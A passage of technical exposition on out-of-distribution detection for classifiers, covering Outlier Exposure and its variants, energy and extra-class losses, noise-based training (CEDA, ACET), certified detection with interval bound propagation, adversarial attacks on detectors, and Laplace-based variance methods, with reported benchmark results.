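Confidence can be low because the input looks like an outlier or because its class is unclear. With ten classes, a clear inlier that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes has a confidence of 0.50. An input whose class is clear, with a probability of 0.95, also has a confidence of 0.50 if $w = 0.47$, meaning it is slightly more typical of the outliers than of the inliers.

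Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but half of the photographs show the side that is the same in every country. The best prediction for these photographs is the uniform distribution over countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, the best prediction for them is also uniform, so Outlier Exposure gives no way to tell half of the coins from poker chips, although the two are easy to tell apart by eye.

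### Results on images and text

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues compared eight classifiers with copies fine-tuned with outliers. Both versions used confidence as the detection score. The classifiers for small images (SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets) trained on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web photographs that its creators later withdrew. The other image classifiers used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and the text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. They tested each classifier on eight to ten other outlier datasets, with one outlier for every five inliers.

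The table gives averages over these datasets and ten runs. The false positive rate is the share of inliers wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of image outliers or 90% of text outliers.

| Inliers | False positive rate, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
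| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Detection improved in every row, and some of the improvement carried over to very different outliers. The house-number classifier had trained only on natural photographs, but its FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

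The averages include artificial images, which can be easy to detect. For CIFAR-10, three of the eight test sets consist of random noise or computer-generated blobs, and on these the average FPR95 fell from 26.1% to 0.6%. On the five sets of photographs it fell from 40.3% to 14.9%, which is still a large improvement. The 14.9% figure is a better guide to how the detector would do on real images than the overall average of 9.5%.

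The method helped little or not at all when the test outliers closely resembled the inliers. The Places365 classifier's FPR95 on photographs from 69 other scene categories was 87.3% before fine-tuning and 87.5% afterwards, and a CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images. These cases fit the density formula, since an unseen kind of scene can look more like the known scenes than the outlier collection.

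The same fine-tuned network detects outliers better when the score is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, the quantity in the outlier term, instead of the confidence. Inputs with a low cross-entropy are flagged. This score takes account of all the probabilities. Suppose two outputs for ten classes both have a confidence of 0.5. If the other nine classes share the rest equally, the cross-entropy is 2.67. If a second class has 0.49 and the other eight share the remaining 0.01 equally, it is 5.49, so this input looks much more like an inlier that is hard to classify. With this score, average FPR95 fell further in all four image experiments that Hendrycks and colleagues report, for instance from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365.

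They also checked whether confidence matched accuracy on an equal mixture of inliers and outliers, counting every answer on an outlier as wrong. They first tuned the temperature of both versions of the CIFAR-10 network on inliers. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points for the ordinary network and 9.3 for the one trained with outliers. Confidence can never fall below $1/K$, which is too high for an input that has no correct class. Rescaling confidence so that $1/K$ becomes zero reduced the gap to 6.7 points.

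### Density models

Outlier Exposure also works with models that have no classes, such as density models, which learn how probable each image is under the training distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10. It usually assigned a higher density to a house number than to a CIFAR-10 image, though one would expect outliers to get a low density. Using low density as the outlier score therefore gave an AUROC of 15.8% for house numbers.

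For fine-tuning they used pairs of one inlier and one outlier. With $N$ pixels per image, the loss for each pair was

$$\max\big\{0,\; N - \log p(x_{\text{in}}) + \log p(x_{\text{out}})\big\}$$

The loss is zero once the inlier's log density exceeds the outlier's by an average of one unit per pixel. Two epochs of training with it raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8% and the average over eight outlier datasets from 65.8% to 83.7%. The model still detected house numbers poorly. When it caught 95% of them, it also wrongly flagged 86.9% of inliers.

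Bitterwolf and colleagues offer an explanation for the original failure. They prove that even a perfect density model ranks images in the same order as an ideal classifier that separates inliers from uniform noise. Telling photographs from noise requires little knowledge of what the photographs show. When they trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10, it detected uniform noise perfectly but averaged an AUROC of 45.9% on seven other kinds of outlier, slightly worse than guessing.

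### Energy margins

Later methods changed the outlier term, and one change removes the ambiguity in the coin example. *Energy* here means a quantity computed from the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07. Adding 10 to all three lowers the energy to −14.07 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. A network's energy can therefore indicate how familiar an input is, while its probabilities indicate the input's likely class.

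*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced a loss that does this. It keeps the ordinary cross-entropy on inliers and adds

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[\max\{0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\}^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{training outliers}}\big[\max\{0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x)\}^2\big]\Big)$$

The loss penalizes inliers with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$, where $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$. Without these margins, a network could keep lowering the loss forever by making the energies more extreme.

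Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out the optimum for this loss too. If $v(x)$ is the inlier density divided by the sum of both densities, the best energy is

$$E^*(x) = m_{\text{out}} - v(x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

With illustrative margins of −20 and −5, the best energy is −15 where inliers are twice as dense as outliers, and −5.1 where inliers are a hundred times less dense than outliers. The formula does not include the true class probabilities, so a coin and a poker chip get different energies whichever side of the coin is visible.

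The class probabilities at this optimum are the same as an ordinary classifier's, so the energy loss improves detection only for users who score inputs by energy. The uniform target is the better choice for someone who needs the softmax confidence itself to be low on outliers.

*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) adapts the energy loss to outlier collections in which some classes are much more common than others. It penalizes outliers from the common classes more strongly by adjusting both the margin and the weight of the penalty for each outlier.

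### An extra class for outliers

A simpler way to separate how familiar an input is from which class it belongs to is to add an extra output class and label every training outlier with it. The optimal probability of this class depends only on the densities of familiar inputs and outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with such a class were less competitive than ordinary ones, even when trained on outliers.

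When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison under equal conditions, most of the difference disappeared. They used one architecture, one collection of training outliers and $\lambda = 1$, and trained the networks with outliers from scratch, except for the energy network, which they fine-tuned for 10 epochs. The table shows the average share of test outliers that each detector accepted when set to accept 95% of inliers, followed by classification accuracy.

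| Training and score | CIFAR-10: outliers accepted | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: outliers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 53.0% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 77.2% |
| Outlier Exposure, confidence | 15.2% | 95.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Energy margins, energy | 18.6% | 94.1% | 35.9% | 73.5% |
| Extra class, its probability | 18.8% | 95.2% | 31.1% | 77.6% |
| Extra class, highest probability of any ordinary class | 16.5% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 77.6% |

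Training with outliers made far more difference than the choice of loss. Outlier Exposure had the best average on CIFAR-10, although it mixes familiarity with class ambiguity. The probability of the extra class is the ideal score when test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers. In practice they come from other sources, and class ambiguity then also helps identify them, because an unfamiliar object often fits none of the classes well.

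When the application is unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the score in the last row. With coins from 20 countries, this score is about 0.05 for the common side and close to zero for a poker chip, so it also works for the coin example.

Already having a trained classifier is a reason to prefer the original Outlier Exposure loss over adding an extra class. The original loss leaves the output layer unchanged, whereas *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, which applies both methods to plant diseases, reports that adding a class to a fine-tuned network disrupts its features. In that study, training with the extra class therefore started again from the weights of a general image classifier.

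### Confidence control

Neural networks are often more confident on inliers than their accuracy justifies. To bring the two into line, Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term for the average confidence on inliers. They also changed the outlier term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[-\log p_y\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A - \mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[\max_c p_c\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{\text{training outliers}}\;\sum_{c=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K} - p_c\Big|$$

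Here $A$ is the network's accuracy on its training data, measured after ordinary training and then held fixed. The middle term is zero when average confidence on the inliers equals $A$. A network usually classifies most of its training images correctly, so $A$ is high and the term can also keep inlier confidence from falling along with outlier confidence.

The last term sums the distance of each class probability from $1/K$. For the earlier output, with one probability of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, the sum is 1.62, close to its maximum of 1.8 for ten classes. Unlike cross-entropy, this sum has almost no slope when the network is nearly certain. At a confidence of 0.999, its derivative with respect to the top logit is about 0.002, compared with 0.9 for the cross-entropy term, so it does little to correct the most overconfident predictions.

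Their results were nevertheless better than the 2019 results for fine-tuning. FPR95 fell from 9.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100, and the false positive rate on film reviews fell from 27.3% to 17.9%. However, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, at 93.9% against 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% against 75.7% on CIFAR-100. Without the middle term, it was lower still, at 92.7% and 71.3%.

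Part of the gain may come from longer training. Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned for 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, while Hendrycks and colleagues had used 10. Training from scratch with the original loss had already reached an FPR95 of 6.2% and an accuracy of 95.7% on CIFAR-10. Confidence control is therefore mainly useful when one has to start from a trained classifier.

### Targets between certain and uniform

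Several recent variants of Outlier Exposure replace the uniform target with a less extreme one. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) blends an inlier with an outlier pixel by pixel and blends their targets in the same proportion. For an image that is 70% inlier, the target puts 0.7 on the inlier's class and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over all the classes. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mixes logits instead of images. Both methods are meant for fine-grained problems, in which outliers differ from inliers only in small details.

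Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target because it ignores how an outlier relates to the classes. A school bus is not a truck, but it is more like a truck than a cat. Their target is the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature $T$. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the prediction is 94%, 5% and 2%. A temperature of 4 turns it into a target of 54%, 26% and 20%, which keeps the order of the classes. If $p$ is the prediction on an outlier, $q_T$ the softened version and $u$ the uniform distribution, the outlier term is

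$$D(q_T, u) + D(p, q_T)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The network learns $T$ during training, within limits of 1 and 10, either together with its weights or in alternating steps.

Their theoretical argument is that a uniform target shrinks the differences between an outlier's logits too much. It relies on an upper limit on the gap between average confidence on inliers and on outliers, but a trained network's gap could be anywhere below that limit. The original loss also keeps some of the relation between a bus and a truck, because its optimal output includes the true class probabilities wherever inliers and outliers overlap. At any temperature above 1, a prediction equals its own softened version only if it is uniform, so the new target makes each step towards uniformity smaller without changing the end point.

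The case for the method therefore depends on its results. The table gives the share of outliers that the network accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. In these results, the network learns $T$ together with its weights. ImageNet-200 is a set of photographs in 200 classes, and near outliers are those that resemble the inliers.

| Inliers | Near outliers, uniform target | Near, softened target | Far outliers, uniform target | Far, softened target |
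|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Softening helped in all six comparisons, and accuracy on inliers rose slightly on all three datasets. Four of the six gains were about two points. For CIFAR-100, the gain was only 0.6 points on near outliers but 8.7 on far ones. Preserving the relations between classes may account for only part of that larger gain, because a control that apparently used random soft targets also brought the share of far outliers accepted down, to 50.2%. A fixed temperature of 4.5 averaged 46.3%, about the same as the learned temperature, but its standard deviation between runs was 9.6 points instead of 2.3.

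Wan and colleagues also tested MixOE, which did much worse than the original loss on CIFAR-10. It accepted 51.5% of near outliers, or 47.1% when combined with softened targets. Blending images produces training examples close to the inliers, but this evidently does not help on every dataset.

### Accuracy on altered inliers

These comparisons measure accuracy on ordinary test images. In use, a classifier also receives photographs that belong to its training classes but look different from the training images, a change known as covariate shift. Users generally want these photographs classified correctly.

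*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with Outlier Exposure and one without. The network trained with outliers was over 10% less accurate under covariate shift. It detected most datasets of unfamiliar classes better, but not MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as training outliers.

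The drop in accuracy is consistent with the optimal output derived above, which preserves the top class only where inliers occur. An altered photograph may lie where there are no training inliers. If training outliers occur there, the optimal output is uniform, so all classes tie. If they don't, the training loss doesn't determine the output. A negligible change in accuracy on the standard test set is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on altered inputs. Anyone who expects such inputs should measure accuracy on them separately, before and after adding outliers to training.

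## Lowering confidence in the worst case around noise images

Outlier Exposure lowers confidence on its training outliers, but an image that differs only slightly from one of them may still get high confidence. Someone who wants an outlier to pass as familiar can search for such an image. Around the time Outlier Exposure appeared, Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that use artificial noise images instead of collected photographs. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) lowers confidence on the noise images. ACET, the method from the scaling test, searches near each noise image for the image that gets the highest confidence, then lowers confidence on the one it finds.

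### Making the noise images

Hein and colleagues wanted outliers that certainly belong to none of the training classes, without having to guess which outliers would turn up in use. Noise meets this requirement, since the chance of drawing a recognisable digit or dog at random is close to zero. They made each noise image in three steps:

1. For half of the images, take a training image and shuffle its pixels. For the other half, draw every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1.
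2. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation lies between 1.0 and 2.5.
3. Stretch the contrast so that the pixel values again span the range from 0 to 1.

Shuffling destroys the shapes in a real image but keeps its pixel values. Blurring turns fine grain into larger patches, which look a little more like the smooth areas of a photograph. It also reduces contrast, which the last step restores. For all 100 epochs, each training batch is half noise images and half real images.

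### The CEDA penalty

CEDA adds the logarithm of the confidence on each noise image $z$ to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\Big[\log \max_c p_c(z)\Big]$$

Like the outlier term in Outlier Exposure, CEDA's penalty is lowest when every class has the same probability, but it depends only on the top class's probability. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.5. The CEDA penalty is then $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, however the network divides the other half. The Outlier Exposure term also depends on that division, because each very small probability raises it.

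The slopes differ as well. The derivative of the CEDA penalty with respect to the top logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the confidence. For Outlier Exposure it is $p - 1/K$. With ten classes, this gives:

| Confidence | Slope of the CEDA penalty | Slope of the Outlier Exposure term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

CEDA therefore does little to lower a network's confidence on an outlier when that confidence is already close to 100%. This probably matters little when training includes noise images from the first epoch, since an untrained network rarely makes confident predictions. The cross-entropy term looks like the safer choice for fine-tuning an overconfident classifier.

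In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compared the two penalties using the same photographs as training outliers and described the difference as typically minor in practice. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 97.9% with CEDA and 97.6% with Outlier Exposure. However, they got better results with ACET when they replaced the log confidence with the cross-entropy term.

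### Searching a box around each noise image

A small colour image in CIFAR-10 format has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise images cover very little of the space around them. ACET deals with this by replacing the penalty at $z$ with the highest penalty in a box around it:

$$\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \log \max_c p_c(u)$$

The box contains every image $u$ whose pixel values each differ from those in $z$ by at most $\epsilon$. Hein and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$, almost a third of the range from black to white.

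Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so ACET approximates it with projected gradient descent, a standard search method. Each step changes the pixel values by up to 0.0075 in the direction that raises confidence, then moves any value outside the box back to its edge. The search takes 40 steps, just enough to move a pixel from the centre of the box to its edge, a distance of 0.3. The network then trains on the resulting image. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ACET needs roughly 20 times as much computation as CEDA.

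The search for the worst case around a noise image almost never ends at an inlier, which is an advantage of training on noise. If a training outlier closely resembled an inlier, the search might end at one, and the penalty would then lower confidence where it should be high.

### Results on noise and photographs

Hein and colleagues trained three networks on each of four datasets: one normally, one with CEDA and one with ACET. They tested the networks on other image datasets not used for training or tuning, and on new noise images generated the same way. They also created "adversarial noise" by searching the box around each noise image with 200 steps instead of 40. The table shows mean maximum confidence for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the lowest possible value is 10%.

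| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (inliers) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

CEDA made the network completely uncertain on noise but almost certain on nearby images. Its AUROC on adversarial noise was 3.2%, meaning these images nearly always got higher confidence than real inliers, while ACET's was 99.9%. ACET's search was not always necessary. On MNIST, CEDA alone lowered confidence on adversarial noise to 10.2%, compared with 16.2% for ACET.

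Neither method harmed classification much. The CIFAR-10 test error was 8.87% with both normal training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. On MNIST, the test error rose from 0.51% with normal training to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET, which is 23 and 15 more mistakes in 10,000 digits.

The results on photographs are less encouraging. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, confidence fell steeply on house numbers but not at all on classrooms. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, and Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the outliers are structured like the inliers. The loss constrains the network only where inliers or noise images occur, and a classroom photograph has more in common with other photographs than with blurred noise. House numbers, with their large smooth areas, may be closer to the noise. For a classifier trained on house numbers, classrooms look nothing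 like the inliers, and confidence on them dropped from 72.2% to 36.4% with CEDA and to 14.8% with ACET.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CEDA on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and comparing their results with these suggests that noise works as well as photographs for some outliers but not others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 97.8% with noise and 97.9% with photographs. On classrooms, it was 86.4% with noise, slightly below the 87.2% of normal training, and 98.9% with photographs. The two papers used different networks, but the normally trained ones had similar scores on classrooms, so most of the gap there is probably due to the training outliers.

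Adding noise to real images did not help either. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted images as training outliers, the classifier soon memorised the statistical pattern of the distortion and did not get better at detecting new outliers. Noise is therefore a poor substitute for photographs when the outliers the classifier meets in use will be photographs. ACET's search does not have to start from noise, though, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ACET worked much better when it started from photographs.

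### Interval bound propagation

A search can miss a confident image in a box even when one exists. Training for low confidence makes such searches less reliable because it can flatten the network's output around outliers. Where the output is completely flat, the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which calculates an upper limit on confidence that holds for every image in the box.

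The calculation starts with a lower limit $\underline{x}_j$ and an upper limit $\overline{x}_j$ for each pixel, and passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. For a ReLU unit with weights $w_j$ and constant $b$, the largest possible output is at most

$$\overline{h} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j \big[\max(w_j, 0)\,\overline{x}_j + \min(w_j, 0)\,\underline{x}_j\big] + b\Big)$$

A unit's output is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. Swapping the limits gives the smallest possible output. For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −1, no constant, and inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 that can each change by up to 0.1. Its output is at most $2 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1$ and at least $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$.

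The limits from interval bound propagation always hold, but they can be much wider than necessary because the method ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. If two units both output the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method only bounds it between −0.2 and 0.2. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so the method suits shallow networks.

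At the last layer, the method computes an upper limit $\overline{g}_{kl}$ on the gap between the logits of every pair of classes, with $\overline{g}_{kk} = 0$. Confidence depends only on these gaps, so

$$\max_{u \,\in\, \text{box}} \text{confidence}(u) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\overline{g}_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence is at most 23% throughout the box. If the gaps can reach 5, the limit is 94%, which is too high to be useful.

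The training method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), lowers these limits directly. Its penalty for an outlier is

$$\log\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_{k,l}\,\overline{g}_{kl}\big)^2\Big)$$

Early in training the limits can be very large, and the logarithm stops them from overwhelming the loss on the inliers. For example, a gap of 1,000 produces a penalty of 13 instead of 500,000. Even so, the box and the weight of the penalty have to grow slowly. If the full penalty applies from the start, the network collapses to uniform predictions for every input and does not recover.

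The resulting certificate covers one outlier and every image in the box around it. It does not show whether a new input is an outlier, and it does not cover altered inliers. Its main use is to measure how well a detector would do if somebody altered every test outlier in the worst possible way.

### Outlier Exposure under attack

Bitterwolf and colleagues report this measurement as two further versions of the AUROC. For the attacked AUROC, they replace the confidence on each outlier with the highest confidence that their searches found in its box. For the guaranteed AUROC, they use the upper limit from interval bound propagation. They leave the inliers unaltered in both cases. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two values.

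The table covers a house-number classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images and a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers. Pixel values could change by up to 0.03 for the house-number classifier and by up to 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and is hardly visible. Every method except normal training used photographs as training outliers.

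| Training | House-number classifier: unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed | CIFAR-10 classifier: unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0% | 87.7% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% | 97.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| ACET | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 0% |
| GOOD | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 75.5% | 58.9% | 56.9% |

A CIFAR-10 model trained with Outlier Exposure detected unaltered images of house numbers almost perfectly, but after tiny changes to these images, it gave them higher confidence than nearly all inliers. A guarantee of 0% means only that no useful limit was available. It does not measure how well the detector resists attacks.

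For the house-number classifier, GOOD gave a nearly perfect guarantee with almost no loss in performance. On CIFAR-10, it was worse than normal training at detecting unaltered outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues blame the training outliers. They had removed the CIFAR images themselves, but other photographs of CIFAR-10 classes remained. Forcing low confidence in a whole box around a photograph of a dog also lowers confidence on real inliers. In a variant, they applied the box only to the easiest 80% of the outliers in each batch. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, this raised the AUROC without an attack from 70.0% to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

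Training on boxes can also help with unaltered outliers. An MNIST digit classifier trained with Outlier Exposure had a mean confidence of 87.9% on handwritten letters, compared with 27.1% for one trained with GOOD, although neither had trained on letters. With GOOD, confidence on the digits was still 98.4%. The guarantee did not extend to letters, where the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% in a box of size 0.3.

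GOOD reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as normal training. However, this comparison uses a network shallow enough for interval bound propagation, and a normally trained ResNet-18 reaches about 95%. Training also took 900 epochs, starting from a network already trained with CEDA. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) could not get an accuracy above 25% with the same procedure on CIFAR-100 (*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*).

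### A separate certified detector

Meinke and colleagues avoided most of this cost by using two networks. A small one estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is an inlier, and trains with interval bound propagation on the outliers. The other is an ordinary classifier with class probabilities $p_c(x)$. The combined prediction is

$$\hat{p}_c(x) = q(x)\,p_c(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

This has the same form as the optimal output for Outlier Exposure, with $q$ in place of the true probability that the input is an inlier. Since $p_c$ cannot exceed 1, the combined confidence is at most $1/K + (1 - 1/K)\,q$. With ten classes, if $q$ stays below 0.2 throughout a box, confidence there stays below 28%, even if an attack has made the classifier completely certain. The guarantee depends only on the small network, so the classifier can be as deep as necessary. The design can also limit confidence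 far from the training data.

They first train the small network and freeze it, then train the classifier by applying the Outlier Exposure loss to the combined prediction. The small network can also be attached to an existing classifier without retraining it, but the guarantees are then somewhat weaker.

On CIFAR-10 the combined model had an accuracy of 95.0%, about the same as Outlier Exposure alone. Its AUROC on house numbers was 98.3% without an attack and 54.1% under attack, and was guaranteed to be at least 53.3% for changes of up to 0.01. The last two figures are close, so the calculated limits were nearly exact. But the guarantee is barely better than random flagging, and for a CIFAR-100 classifier it was only 19.7%. The best guarantee was on larger images, where a classifier for nine types of animal had a guaranteed AUROC of 67.4% on photographs of aircraft.

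Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful limit on the false positive rate under attack. A certified AUROC of this size therefore does not provide a threshold that catches most altered outliers while accepting most inliers.

Their experiments also showed how misleading an attacked AUROC can be. They combined several kinds of search and started them from many points, because any single search gets stuck in flat regions. Under these attacks, an ACET network for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 4.6% on house numbers, compared with the 88.0% that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found in 2020. The network and the training photographs were different, so better attacks may not explain the whole drop. ACET was also inconsistent, and some training runs produced almost no protection. Outlier Exposure's attacked AUROC fell to 0.0%.

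### Later attacks and defences

Detectors that were not trained on outliers share this weakness. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that very small changes to the input defeat Outlier Exposure, ODIN, and a detector based on distances between internal features. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed the same for detectors built on large pretrained models, including one that combines images and text. Combining several detectors helped somewhat.

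Many published defences looked stronger than they were because their evaluations attacked only the classifier, not the detector. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) tested earlier defences with attacks on the detector itself and concluded that the problem was far from solved. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a feature-distance detector caught every altered image from an attack that ignored the detector, but none once the attack took it into account. The modified attack was about as successful as the original. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of protection when the attack does not take the detector into account.

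Several newer defences work with classifiers that are already trained. They add random noise to an input many times and combine the scores of the noisy copies, so that no single small change has much influence. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses smoothing to compute certificates for standard detectors, and adds a generative model that cleans up altered images. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use the median score of the noisy copies and also reward inputs whose scores vary little between copies. Their method did much better than unprotected detectors, but under the strongest attacks it was only slightly better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. The main experiments attacked the underlying score rather than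 the smoothed one, so an attack designed for the full method might do more damage.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with altered inliers. Hein and colleagues considered it a benefit that ACET lowered confidence from 100% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 test images altered to fool the classifier, although the AUROC for detecting these images was only 51.2%. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* treats slightly altered inliers as inliers and trains on both altered inliers and altered outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues that flagging altered inliers causes unnecessary alarms. Meinke and colleagues take a middle position. They still count an inlier with ordinary camera noise as an inlier, but consider some other small changes so untypical that the result is arguably an outlier. Flagging altered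 inliers only creates extra work if the classifier still labels them correctly, but it catches errors if the classifier mislabels them.

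## Raising output variance on outliers without changing the predictions

Outlier Exposure, CEDA and ACET all change the weights that produce a classifier's predictions, so they can also change its accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues' method, Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations (LULA), is designed to lower confidence on outliers without changing those weights. It adds hidden units to a trained network. These units don't affect the network's ordinary output, but they make the output vary more when one samples the weights from a Laplace approximation. The units are trained on inliers and outliers so that this extra variance appears mainly on outliers.

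The first version of the method appeared in October 2020 and a revised one in 2021. Both use the same kind of unit but differ in their loss, networks and training outliers, so their results aren't comparable.

### How output variance lowers confidence

A classifier with two classes needs only one logit $f$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, turns it into the probability of the first class. For small changes in the weights, the logit is roughly a linear function of them:

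$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta^*) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \theta^*)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. Under a Laplace approximation with covariance $\Sigma$, the logit therefore has mean $f(x;\theta^*)$ and variance

$$v(x) = g(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,g(x)$$

The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian. It has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation, which starts by replacing $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The two functions have the same value and the same slope at zero. The average of the second one is the probability that a normal variable with mean $f$ and variance $v + 8/\pi$ is positive, which is $\Phi\big(f/\sqrt{8/\pi + v}\big)$. Changing back to the sigmoid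 gives

$$p \approx \sigma\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

For a logit of 4, confidence depends on the variance as follows:

| Output variance | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98.2% | 96.7% | 85.8% | 65.3% | 55.0% |

Confidence falls slowly because the variance is under a square root. The formula never changes the sign of the logit, so the predicted class stays the same. Kristiadi and colleagues use this property in their earlier paper on overconfidence to argue that a Laplace approximation does not reduce a two-class network's accuracy.

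### Tuning the prior variance on outliers

The simplest way to raise the output variance is to raise the prior variance, which that earlier paper tuned on both inliers and noise images. This gives only coarse control because, in the formula for $v(x)$, raising the prior variance multiplies the contribution of a weight that the training data do not constrain by the same factor on inliers and outliers. Suppose the gradient of the logit with respect to such a weight is 0.5 on a new inlier and 5 on an outlier. With a prior variance of 1, the weight adds 0.25 to the inlier's output variance and 25 to the outlier's. With a prior variance of 4, it adds 1 and 100. For a weight that the data constrain tightly, the prior variance makes little difference to either.

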